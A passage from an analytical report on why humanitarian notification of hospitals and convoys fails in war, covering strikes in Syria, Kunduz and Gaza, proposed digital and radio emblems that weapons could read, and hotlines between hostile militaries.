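| Rakaya health centre | Russia, January 2019 | 3 May 2019 | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia, March 2018 | 7 May 2019 | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | 14 May 2019 | Armed opposition or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
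| Ariha child protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | 28 July 2019 | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

The attack on Nayrab killed eleven people, five of them children. OCHA had sent the camp's location to two parties that probably had nothing to do with the attack, but had not notified armed opposition groups. Russia had received accurate coordinates for the other three sites, but the Board could not establish whether it had passed them on to the Syrian government.

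In July 2019 the Syrian government wrote to the UN that terrorist groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib province and that none was still a civilian site. A government that declares all hospitals in a province to be military targets would probably not spare one just because it had received the hospital's coordinates, so a lost message seems less important as an explanation. The Board found nothing to support the government's claim in the case of Rakaya, which was treating patients when the strike damaged it.

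The Board reached conclusions on six of the seven sites, according to Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). It attributed one attack to the government, four to the government "and/or its allies", and one to an armed opposition group. It did not name Russia as an attacker. The Moscow Times' *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* (2020) contrasted this with a 2019 *New York Times* investigation that used recordings of Russian pilots and directly implicated Russia in attacks on hospitals. Moscow has denied that its aircraft targeted civilian sites, according to another version of the article.

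The Board also criticised the notification system. OCHA had not sent every notice to every listed recipient, recipients did not always have to acknowledge notices, and organisations measured coordinates in different ways. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, objected that emphasising these faults shifted blame from the attackers to OCHA. The faults were real and may have mattered at Nayrab. The objection is stronger for the other three sites, because an ally of the probable attacker had their correct coordinates.

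### What the strike counts measure

Nobody keeps comprehensive figures on attacks against notified sites. The best-known count for Syria comes from *New York Times* journalists and appears in Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* (2024). Russian or Syrian forces struck 27 of the 182 sites that aid organisations had reportedly notified, or about 15 per cent, in eight months. Just Security dates the period to 2020, but it probably fell mostly in 2019, during the offensive that the Board examined. The journalists also counted 69 reportedly notified sites hit between 2015 and 2020, but that number can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many sites were on the list over those years.

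In Gaza, Human Rights Watch (2024) documented eight attacks between November 2023 and 1 April 2024 in which Israeli forces struck a building or convoy without warning after an aid organisation or UN agency had given Israel its coordinates. The attacks killed at least 15 people and injured at least 16. Human Rights Watch relied on the organisations' accounts, photographs and satellite images, and Israel did not answer its questions. Its list includes the attack on World Central Kitchen. Just Security combined the same research with newspaper reports and counted eight attacks besides that one. Both collected well-documented cases and did not try to establish a total.

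Another count is much higher, with at least 357 notified sites and convoys hit in Gaza before April 2024. It needs caution because it is unclear who compiled it or what counted as a hit, and the definition can change the total greatly. Human Rights Watch also cites 368 incidents at 169 facilities of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, but these cover any facility the fighting affected.

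None of the figures measures how many strikes notification prevented. The 155 Syrian sites that escaped attack in those eight months may include some that pilots avoided because of the list and others that nobody wanted to bomb. To tell these apart, researchers would need records of strikes that planners cancelled, or a comparison with similar sites that were not on the list. Militaries hold the records, and the comparison would be hard to make because hospitals that notify probably differ from those that don't, for example in how close they are to the front.

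### Which failures a better channel can prevent

Information lost on the way is the easiest cause to fix. The undelivered email in Kunduz and the separate annex in Gaza were ordinary administrative failures, and requiring the crew or brigade to confirm receipt could have exposed both. In Syria, OCHA could have sent each notice to every party able to strike the site. The Board recommended doing this, with the Syrian government among the recipients, unless the organisation running the site objected on security grounds.

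Misidentification is only partly a communication problem. The Kunduz crew had the correct coordinates and still chose the wrong building. The Israeli brigade would probably have misread the gunmen even if it had seen the movement plan, since the plan did not mention them. A direct line to the people on the ground could help if someone answers quickly and the officers are willing to wait. There would have been time to use one in the convoy's case, because the brigade raised its concerns before the vehicles reached the warehouse.

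Better delivery of notifications does little when commanders disregard them. In Yemen, according to Just Security, independent experts found that field commanders of the Saudi-led coalition "routinely failed to consult" notification data before approving attacks. In Gaza, an Israeli tank fired on a building housing MSF staff and their families on 20 February 2024, killing two people. Israel later confirmed that it had received the coordinates. The army said it had identified the building as a place of "terror activity" but published no findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether soldiers ignored the notice or had reason to override it. A compulsory check before firing, which only a more senior officer could override, might reduce such cases, but the armed force would have to include it in its own rules.

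Some of Israel's other explanations are even harder to classify. An Israeli commander told UNRWA that naval fire on its guest house in December 2023 was an error, although the agency had sent the coordinates that same day. After an air attack hit the wall of a guest house in January 2024, the two aid organisations using it received six different, often contradictory explanations. Israel denied striking an MSF shelter that month, then told MSF that the damage was a side effect of an attack on another target. If that is true, the planners might have had the shelter's location and judged the risk acceptable. Whether that judgement was right is a question of proportionality, which no communication channel can settle.

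When the attack is deliberate, the channel has nothing to repair. It can still preserve evidence that the attacker knew what the site was.

### Notified locations as a target list

Notification could also help a belligerent that wants to hit hospitals. Articles of War's *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*, by two Stanford legal scholars, warns that when a party is unwilling to obey the law, such systems are at best ineffective and at worst give it a list of targets. Some medical organisations in Syria had withheld their coordinates for this reason.

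The evidence that attackers in Syria used the list in this way is circumstantial. Russia had accurate coordinates for several sites that its ally probably attacked, which supports the suspicion. However, the strikes on Rakaya, Ariha and Kafr Nabutha came about four, ten and fourteen months after OCHA had sent the coordinates, and the first and last coincided with an offensive in the area. An air force using the list to find hospitals would probably have struck sooner. Attackers can also find a working hospital through informants or by watching ambulance traffic. The list may have made aiming easier, but there is no good evidence that it determined which places were hit. Comparing strike rates at listed and unlisted hospitals might settle the matter, if anyone had the data.

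The Stanford scholars discuss not notifying parties that deliberately attack protected sites, or obscuring exact locations. Both options have serious drawbacks. An air force that isn't notified can claim ignorance after the next strike, and choosing which parties to exclude could make OCHA look partisan. Blurring a hospital's position to within a kilometre would hide it among hundreds of buildings in a town, so a pilot trying to avoid it would learn almost nothing. Letting each organisation choose the recipients seems the least bad option, since its staff bear the risk. Methods of checking a target against a list without disclosing the list might eventually make this choice easier.

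### When software proposes or selects the target

Armed forces could have software compare every proposed target with the no-strike list, hundreds of times a day, without the lapses of a tired or forgetful person. There seems to be no public inquiry as detailed as the one on Kunduz into a strike for which software selected the target, so the effect of such a check has to be inferred from the older cases.

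Kunduz shows that it would matter which coordinates software checked against the list. The coordinates that the ground force sent were correct, so checking them would have revealed no conflict. The software would have had to check the point at which the guns were aimed. The crew transmitted that position a minute before firing, which would have left enough time for an automatic alarm. Software could also have compared the two positions and halted the attack, because they were about 400 metres apart.

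Another choice is how large to make the protected area. MSF had sent one position for the main building and another for an office about 38 metres away. A 100-metre circle around each would have covered the place the gunship hit but not the intended target 400 metres away. With 500-metre circles, the software would have flagged both. In a dense city, circles that large could trigger so many alarms that crews would learn to dismiss them.

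A fixed list is much less useful for a convoy. According to Binskin, the World Central Kitchen trucks did not follow the agreed route, although the charity said its convoy had. He said the charity's vehicles then headed for Rafah instead of returning to their starting point as planned. Software given only the plan would not have predicted their location. Binskin recommended giving the Israeli military access to aid organisations' live GPS positions, and acknowledged that this would require a high degree of trust.

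Software also repeats an error wherever the same data are used. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 500 on an outdated list is a protected site. An armed force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit such a site about once every 25 days. At 340 a day, the average for US forces in the first weeks of the 2026 campaign in Iran, it will hit one about every day and a half. The Kunduz inquiry took seven weeks from the strike to the commander's approval. In that time, the faster force would hit about 33 protected sites if nobody corrected the list. The comparison between the two forces holds for any fixed rate of error. Old data can cause the same harm without AI, and may have done so in the strike on the school in Minab.

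A better list of protected sites would not help if a weapon misidentifies its target. Armed men were close to the charity's vehicles near the warehouse in Gaza, and the hospital in Kunduz fit the description of the target. A program that searches for gunmen or a T-shaped building could make the same mistakes, and every weapon running it could make them on the same night. Some of the Kunduz crew voiced doubts. An autonomous weapon would do something comparable only if its designers had programmed it to stop and query a person in specified situations, and if it still had a link to someone who could answer.

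A call for help also achieves less when an attack is fast. The attack in Kunduz lasted long enough for a phone call to matter, even though the call took 19 minutes to have an effect. The three strikes on the World Central Kitchen vehicles took four minutes in all, so a call chain as slow as the one in Kunduz could not have saved anyone in those vehicles. If a weapon destroys itself in its only attack, any call made after the hit is too late.

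## Could a protected site identify itself directly to a weapon?

A clinic that could signal to an approaching weapon would not have to rely on a liaison office to pass on its address. In the hypothetical case of State A's lost drone, the operators could no longer reach the drone, but a transmitter on the clinic's roof might have, and the water tanker could have carried one too. This would work only if the drone had a receiver and was programmed to break off its attack when it picked up the signal.

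The law of armed conflict has provided for such signals since 1977, mainly for medical aircraft and ships. The ICRC is developing an equivalent for computers and networks, which it calls the digital emblem. Emblems that a drone could read on a building or a vehicle are a separate and much less developed idea.

### Lights, radio and transponder codes

A red cross on a hull is of little use to a pilot at night or to a submarine crew. By the 1970s, the ICRC no longer thought a visual emblem was enough for effective protection, according to two of its advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*. Annex I to Additional Protocol I therefore added other signals. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) contains the amended version, in force since March 1994.

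| Signal | Main users | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light, 60 to 100 flashes a minute | Medical aircraft, ships and vehicles | That the craft is probably medical |
| Radio message in English | Medical transports | Call sign, position, number and type of vehicles, route and times |
| Radar transponder code | Medical aircraft and other medical transports | A code that the authorities have assigned and notified to all parties |
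| Underwater sound, for example at 5 kHz | Hospital ships | The letters YYY in Morse code, then the ship's call sign |

Under the annex, the only aircraft that may use the blue light are medical ones. Vehicles and ships of any kind may also use it unless the warring parties agree otherwise. Even this simple signal had technical problems. Sweden rejected the amended rules on lights and radio, partly because field experiments had shown that blue glass domes could shatter in the cold air at high altitude.

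None of these signals proves who sent it. A belligerent that learned a hospital ship's transponder code could set the same code on a supply ship.

The annex invites states and warring parties to agree on additional signals at any time, and lets warring parties set up a similar electronic system for medical vehicles and ships by special agreement. Two warring parties could therefore agree on a beacon for their drones to recognise without waiting for a new treaty. The annex also states that its rules do not themselves create the right to protection, so a hospital keeps its legal protection even if its transmitter breaks.

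Only medical units and transports may use these signals, which excludes a food convoy like World Central Kitchen's. The annex also recommends black primer under the red paint of an emblem, which makes the shape easier to recognise with infrared instruments. A food charity could do the same at little cost to make its roof logos easier to detect at night.

### How a hospital would mark its computers

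Someone attacking a hospital's server from another country cannot see the cross on its roof. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario from the ICRC in which one state's malware spreads automatically through the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The attackers learn through reconnaissance that some of the machines carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the program to spare those machines. Such malware is the closest thing in the project to an autonomous weapon, because it spreads to new targets without a person choosing each one.

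The ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, developed it. An ADEM emblem is a small file with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose a hospital in State B wants to protect its patient records from State A.

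1. An authority, such as B's government or an NGO, signs an endorsement. This confirms that a certain public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain internet addresses and set a maximum lifetime for each emblem.
2. The hospital writes an emblem that lists its server's address and the dates between which the emblem is valid, then signs it. In Linker's example, an emblem lasts about 31 days.
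3. The hospital publishes the emblem and the endorsement. One method, which Linker (2026), in *ADEM over DNS*, describes, is to put both in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
4. A's cyber operators obtain the files before attacking. Their software checks every signature and date, whether the emblem covers the server in question, and whether it stays within the authority's limits.

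The result also depends on whom A trusts. If only B's government endorses the hospital, A may still suspect a trick even if all the signatures are valid. The design lets several authorities endorse the same hospital, so a neutral state could vouch for it as well. The hospital must also link its main key to its name in public logs, which prevents it from later denying that it owned the key.

### Checking without raising the alarm

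A's operators will not check for emblems if doing so warns B of an attack. An early problem statement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2024), which writes technical standards for the internet, therefore required that an emblem never reveal whether anyone is inspecting it, and concluded that protected systems should send out their emblems unprompted. With the DNS method, an attacker has to look the emblem up, but could send the request through a large public service that many other people use.

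The IETF's current draft requirements are somewhat more flexible. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) accepts that some parties might detect a check, as long as the person checking can stay anonymous within a large enough group. Each design must specify who could detect a check and under what conditions.

After an attack, the hospital might prove that its emblem was available at the time, but because of this secrecy it should have no way to show that A looked at it. Only A could hold that proof, and A would have little reason to produce it.

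The hospital can withdraw an emblem by no longer publishing it, for example if it decides that the emblem attracts attackers. However, anyone who saved a copy can present it until it expires. If the hospital withdraws a 31-day emblem after three days, a saved copy could still pass the check for another 28 days. A shorter lifetime reduces this problem but requires the hospital to sign new emblems more often, which may be difficult during a war. A stolen signing key is more serious, because the thief can make new emblems until the endorsement expires or those who check emblems learn of the theft.

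Signatures also do not stop a network's owner from cheating. Liskij and colleagues point out that an administrator could give a military computer the address of a protected one, or route its traffic through the protected machine. They built a prototype that makes this harder. A secure part of the protected computer's processor adds a new token to every encrypted connection the computer opens, which takes about 144 milliseconds each time. But an attacker can check that the token comes from that machine only if they already have a hidden program on it. They also warn that known techniques can extract secret keys from such processors, which would let someone copy the emblem.

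### The standards and the trials so far

The IETF's working group on digital emblems began work in July 2025, and a finished standard is probably still some way off. According to the group's history, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the last call for comments on the requirements was due by 30 November 2025, but the requirements were still a draft in June 2026. In spring 2026 they were the only document the group had adopted, and Linker's ADEM specification was only a related proposal.

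On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented an ADEM prototype at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and launched a second phase of development. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, but further testing and refinement will take several years. There seem to be no published results yet, or public accounts of an armed force using the prototype to decide whether to attack. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that the new phase would also have to settle who could certify an organisation as humanitarian.

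Political support is broad but general. In October 2024 an international conference that includes all 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions encouraged the ICRC to continue its consultations. A coalition of technology companies later pledged support for the emblem. States would still have to write it into law, either by amending Annex I or by negotiating a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer.

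### Emblems that a drone could read

The IETF group's present mandate requires every emblem to identify its object by a domain name, which a tent does not have, so the group's work does not yet cover a beacon on a clinic. The IETF's earlier *Digital Emblem Models* (2024) listed radio beacons, transponders and optical marks among the ways to present an emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that later standards could cover a chip attached to a physical object, and they also mention possible emblems for journalists, schools and water towers.

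The most detailed proposal for weapons is *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), researchers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg and a military staff college. In their proposal, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The approaching weapon uses that signal and its own GPS position to locate the transmitter, then checks a database for a protected site registered there. If there is one, the weapon sends a radio query to the hospital, where an electronic tag answers. The weapon must then stop its attack and leave the area.

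This is a design on paper, without test results, and no armed force is publicly known to use such a system. The database is another list of notified sites that someone has to keep up to date. The beacon and tag also confirm that equipment is operating at the site, but not that the building is still a clinic.

The paper's rough range estimates suggest that electronic tags are the weakest option. A radar beacon might have a range of about 100 km, although a low-flying drone would have to be closer to detect it because of the horizon. Electronic tags work over a few metres to about 2 km. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 2 km in 40 seconds, and a missile at 250 metres a second would take eight. A camera might recognise a painted sign only from about 100 metres, which would leave the drone two seconds.

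Sending a query to a tag would also reveal the weapon's approach, whereas a weapon that only listens for a beacon stays hidden. Armed forces would probably object to being revealed, for the same reason that cyber operators want to check emblems unnoticed. A signed message from the beacon could replace the query, but an ordinary digital certificate takes up one to two kilobytes. That may be too much for some radio signals, and a passive tag holds only about one kilobyte.

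### Would a beacon make a hospital safer?

A beacon that warns a careful attacker also helps one who is looking for hospitals to attack. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, and that the opposite proved true. He was defending the emblem for computers, however, and gave no figures. The experience of medical organisations in Syria gives reason for more caution. It is better to let each site decide whether to use an emblem, as the IETF draft does. That choice is harder to reverse for a building than for a server, because turning off a beacon does not hide a clinic once an enemy has recorded its position. Notification at least lets an organisation choose who receives its coordinates.

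Even if nobody can forge the clinic's signature, a belligerent could record its signal and replay it from an ammunition store three kilometres away. The German design would detect this if the weapon could reach the database, since no protected site would be registered at the store. Without a database, the clinic could include its coordinates in the signed message, and the weapon could compare them with the source of the signal. Neither check would work reliably if someone were also interfering with the weapon's GPS. Faking is harder to prevent for an ambulance, because its equipment must sign a new position every few minutes and anyone who steals the ambulance also gets the equipment.

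Hinck and colleagues expect an emblem that stops weapons automatically to invite more misuse than a painted cross. A person who sees a cross on an ammunition store may notice that something is wrong, but a weapon programmed to respond to the signal will turn away. Its operators may never learn that this happened, and investigators cannot photograph a radio signal. The researchers therefore want a central, neutral body to issue and revoke emblems, and suggest the ICRC. The ICRC wants no central authority for its own digital emblem, so that those responsible for each user can decide when and where to display it without outside permission. This suits a hospital that has to act quickly, but the enemy must then decide whether to trust the authority behind the emblem. Under either arrangement, revocation is difficult if the weapon has no communications link, because it can only recognise revocations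 made before launch.

To discourage fakes, the signal could pause the attack and alert a person to check the site. Hinck and colleagues suggest this for unclear cases. It would also fit the law better than an automatic veto, since a hospital can lose its protection. But A's drone was cut off by jamming and could not have alerted anyone. Designers must decide in advance whether such a weapon breaks off, which rewards fakes, or continues, which makes a genuine emblem useless.

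Jamming could also drown out the beacon, and a power cut or damaged antenna would silence it. Several kinds of signal together are harder to block, and a painted cross needs no electricity. The more important safeguard is how the weapon's software responds when it detects no signal. Liskij and colleagues note that a failed check on a computer does not prove that the computer is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with the token. Likewise, failure to detect an emblem at a clinic does not show that a weapon may attack it.

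A weapon may also have no receiver, or its operators may have switched it off. Hinck and colleagues think that every country would have to take part, and that older weapons would need new equipment or have to go out of service. They add that an armed force could disable the feature and blame a software fault. The emblem would work best if every country took part, but it would still be of some use otherwise. If only one side's drones recognised it, clinics would be safer from that side. The bigger obstacle is that this side would bear the cost and the risk of fakes, while the other side's hospitals would receive most of the benefit. Two belligerents might accept this if each had hospitals within the other's range.

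Most people the law protects will never have an emblem. Families at home do not qualify for one, and many medical NGOs use their own logos even where they could use the red cross. If a weapon recognises civilians only by detecting an emblem, everyone else is in greater danger, as with the lists of notified sites. Hinck and colleagues consider reversing the system for people on foot by tagging all hand-held weapons and sparing anyone not carrying a tag. Armed forces would be very unlikely to agree, because an enemy's tag reader would find their soldiers, and a fighter could gain protection by removing the tag.

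They also suggest training software on drone video to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. This puts the burden on the attacker, as the law does, and requires no equipment from the victims. But it is much harder than reading a signal. The paper's example images include wounded or dead soldiers and others who are hiding, and software would have to distinguish a man who can no longer fight from one lying in ambush.

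## How have hostile armed forces talked during incidents?

In the hypothetical case of State A's lost drone, officers in neutral State C could see the drone on radar, and A's operators knew what it might attack. One armed force would have had to call the other to combine this information, because a beacon on the clinic could not have done so. Rival forces have called each other since the 1960s, mostly about nuclear missiles, warships and crewed aircraft, and more recently about drones.

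Communication lines between hostile armed forces differ mainly in who answers them. A hotline between leaders reaches people who can decide almost anything, but aides first have to find and brief them. At a notification centre, staff on duty day and night exchange messages in fixed formats. A line between military commands connects officers watching the same area. When ships or aircraft meet, their crews can also use agreed signals, such as flags, lights and set radio phrases, without going through headquarters.

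| Arrangement | Who communicates | What it carries | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington line, 1963 | Leaders | Written messages in a crisis | Exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | The US and Soviet (now Russian) governments | Warnings about nuclear accidents and some missile launches | No known withdrawal |
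| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US and Soviet (now Russian) ships, aircraft and naval staffs | Signals, notices of dangerous exercises, complaints | No known withdrawal |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | Duty staff in Washington and Moscow | Notices of missile launches, arms control messages | Russia used them in November 2024 |
| Beijing-Washington lines, 1998 and 2008 | Leaders, and defence officials | Crisis calls | Exist, but China has refused calls |
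| US-Russian line over Syria, 2015 | Air operations officers | Flight plans, planned strikes, complaints | Unclear since the Syrian government fell in December 2024 |
| Belarus's exchanges with Poland and Lithuania | Air defence duty staff | Sightings of drones and other objects | Belarus warned Lithuania in November 2026 |

### What the Cold War lines carried

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union courier. The ambassador later recalled praying that the courier would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In June 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct link. They used an encrypted teleprinter line rather than a telephone, so each side had a written text to translate and consider. Operators sent test messages every hour.

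One message sent over the line was close to what A would have had to tell C. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Israel said the attack was a mistake. A US aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform the parties concerned, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to the Egyptian president. The message explained a movement that Soviet forces could probably see. It was also fairly easy to believe, because they could soon check it against what the planes did.

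The Washington–Moscow hotline was less useful when the two sides already understood each other. President Carter used it in December 1979 to object to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 made some of these messages mandatory. Each government must notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning system if the detection could create such a risk, so the duty to report doesn't fall only on the weapon's owner. A lost drone calls for similar duties on both sides, but the agreement does not cover drones with conventional weapons.

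Most messages between the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres are routine, which is probably good for the centres. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry, and their staff exchange standard forms about missile tests and arms control. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in February 2023, it stopped sending the notices required by that treaty but promised to keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

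On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said that an automatic notice had gone to the United States through the centres 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed a brief advance warning. The notice did not protect anyone in Dnipro. Russia had a strong reason to send it despite very poor relations with the United States, because American satellites would detect the launch but could not identify the type of warhead.

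### Signals between ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It also requires ships to signal what they are about to do and aircraft to take care when approaching. The navies can pass on complaints through their attachés (officers posted to each other's capitals) and are supposed to meet every year to review the complaints.

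The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, judges that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe. But its *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) also describes Soviet warships "shouldering" American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the signing. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The crews on both sides knew what was happening, so better signals would not have changed much.

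Agreed rules may limit the harm from a clash even when they fail to prevent it. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths, but adds that trust has since broken down and that some Indians now consider the agreements almost meaningless.

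### The line over Syria

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, when a US-led coalition was already flying there. The US and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety the next month and opened a telephone line between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian air base near Latakia. Officers used the line daily to keep their aircraft apart.

Although the phone line was used daily, urgent messages could still be delayed. On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft near Deir ez-Zor attacked Syrian government troops they mistook for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer phoned the centre in Qatar but chose to wait for the usual contact rather than give the message to the officer in charge of operations. According to the American inquiry, this delayed the message by 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. Before the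 attack, the coalition had also given the Russians a strike location that was several kilometres off. If the location had been correct, the Russians might have objected before the first bomb fell.

A rule requiring whoever answers to take the message, and allowing them to order a pause, would have removed most of the delay. It would also have helped the hospital in Kunduz a year earlier.

Contact between American and Russian officers did not prevent the fighting near Khasham, in eastern Syria. On the night of 7 February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters attacked a post where American special forces were working with a Kurdish-led militia. Many of the attackers were Russians employed by the Wagner Group, a private military company. American officers had seen the force gathering, and they spoke to their Russian counterparts before, during and after the attack. The Russian command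 said the attackers were not its people. Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, later told senators that he had then ordered the force "annihilated".

American aircraft and artillery attacked it for about three hours. US officials first estimated about 100 dead, and later estimates reached 200 to 300. Russia's foreign ministry eventually acknowledged that several dozen citizens of Russia and neighbouring countries had been killed or wounded.

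The Russian officers answered every call, but either they could not control Wagner or they would not admit that they could. Their denial may have helped to prevent a wider conflict, since the Americans could return fire without expecting to kill Russian soldiers. If a government gave the same answer about an autonomous weapon, the threatened side would feel free to shoot it down, but would not learn what the weapon was looking for or how much longer it could fly.

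Russia announced twice in 2017 that it was suspending its military hotline with the United States for Syria, first after US forces struck a Syrian air base in April and again after they shot down a Syrian aircraft in June. The two militaries stayed in contact after both announcements, probably because Russian and American pilots were flying in the same crowded airspace.

### A drone brought down over the Black Sea

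On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters harassed it for 30 to 40 minutes, dumping fuel on it and flying in front of it. It said one fighter then hit the drone's propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. It said the drone had been flying without a transponder signal in an area Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and had gone out of control after a sharp manoeuvre. Two days later the United States released video from the drone showing a fighter making close passes and, after a break in the picture, a damaged propeller.

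In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired US submarine officer and CNAS fellow, writes that the fighters' conduct would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew, because the agreement defines an aircraft as manned. Shugart found similar gaps in the rules between the United States and China. The two countries' 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It includes an instruction to commanders not to shine lasers at people, but no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Uncrewed craft may also lack the equipment to reply on the usual radio frequencies.

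Closing the gap in the 1972 agreement would have made the interception a clear violation but might not have stopped the pilots. CNAS points out that no such measure prevents a state from deliberately breaking the rules, and 30 minutes of harassment is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

The US command in Europe set up a telephone line to the Russian defence ministry in March 2022 to avoid clashes around Ukraine, and American officials said that November that they had used it once. There is no public sign that either side used it during the interception. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, for the first time in about five months, and so did their most senior generals.

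Those calls may have been easier because only a machine was lost. Shugart argues that uncrewed craft can work as a pressure-release valve, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. He expects them to encourage more frequent confrontations for the same reason. The MQ-9 case fits the first claim, as the United States responded with protests and a video rather than force. One incident cannot show whether confrontations will become more frequent, and neither claim applies to an armed drone that kills someone.

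### Belarus warns its neighbours

The closest real parallel to C's radar officers comes from Belarus, an ally of Russia that is on bad terms with its NATO neighbours. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland from Ukraine and Belarus. The next day the chief of the Belarusian general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that his air defence staff had tracked drones sent off course by Russian and Ukrainian jamming, and that Belarus had notified Poland and Lithuania (Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee, *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night*, 2025).

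According to Muraveiko, Belarusian duty officers exchanged radar information with Poland and Lithuania from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. Belarus reported unknown aircraft approaching its neighbours, and Poland reported drones approaching Belarus from Ukraine. He said the exchange helped Poland scramble its aircraft quickly, and that Belarus shot down some of the stray drones.

Poland confirmed that it had received advance warning, according to European Pravda's *Belarusian leader denies responsibility for drones that flew into Poland and Lithuania* (2025). Poland's chief of staff, General Wiesław Kukuła, said he was surprised that a country causing so much trouble at the land border had chosen to cooperate. Poland's confirmation makes the warning credible but does not support Muraveiko's explanation of why the drones came. Russia denied having targeted Poland and implied that its drones could not reach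 that far, but journalists and Polish authorities identified the wreckage as Russian, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. The drones were probably Gerberas, which are cheap and can carry explosives or serve as decoys. Jamming could explain a few stray drones, but is a less convincing explanation for about twenty in one night.

Belarus had its own reasons to call. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, thinks Minsk wanted to protect its dialogue with the United States and avoid a long Polish blockade of cross-border transport. Belarusian officers may also have wanted to make clear that the drones were not theirs. These motives did not make the radar data less useful, because Poland could check a reported position against its own radar within minutes.

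A warning like this gives little time to act. Shahed-type drones, which Russia uses in large numbers, cruise at roughly 180 km/h. If Belarus reports one 60 km from the border, Poland has about 20 minutes before it crosses. That is enough time to send up fighters, but hardly enough to pass a message through foreign ministries.

Later cases show that the practice continued, at least with Lithuania, and that such a message may contain little. In August 2026 NATO members met to discuss new airspace violations in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026). On 15 September Italian pilots on a NATO mission shot down a drone over central Lithuania that had come from the direction of Belarus. The Lithuanian defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, could not say at first whether the drone was Belarusian or a stray Russian one, according to Balakirev's *Вильнюс направит Минску ноту протеста после инцидента с беспилотником*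 (2026), a report for Russia's state broadcaster. The foreign minister said that Lithuania records every violation and gives the record to the country the aircraft came from. A day later the foreign ministry summoned a Belarusian diplomat and handed over a protest note, according to Lrytas' *URM* (2026).

Belarus called Lithuania again on the night of 10 November 2026. Lithuania's defence minister, Kaunas, said the call came at 22:47 and warned of unidentified objects approaching, according to Pozirk's *Belarus warned Lithuania of approaching drones, Lithuanian defense minister says* (2026). Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that four drones and dozens of what seemed to be weather balloons were moving from Belarus towards NATO's border. It adds that NATO fighters twice tried and failed to shoot down one of the drones, despite the warning.

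When Latvia issued an alert the same month, The Jerusalem Post's *NATO jets activated following airspace threat over Latvia* noted that Ukrainian drones have strayed into neighbouring countries too. This makes it harder for a state receiving a warning to guess whose drone it is and whom to call.

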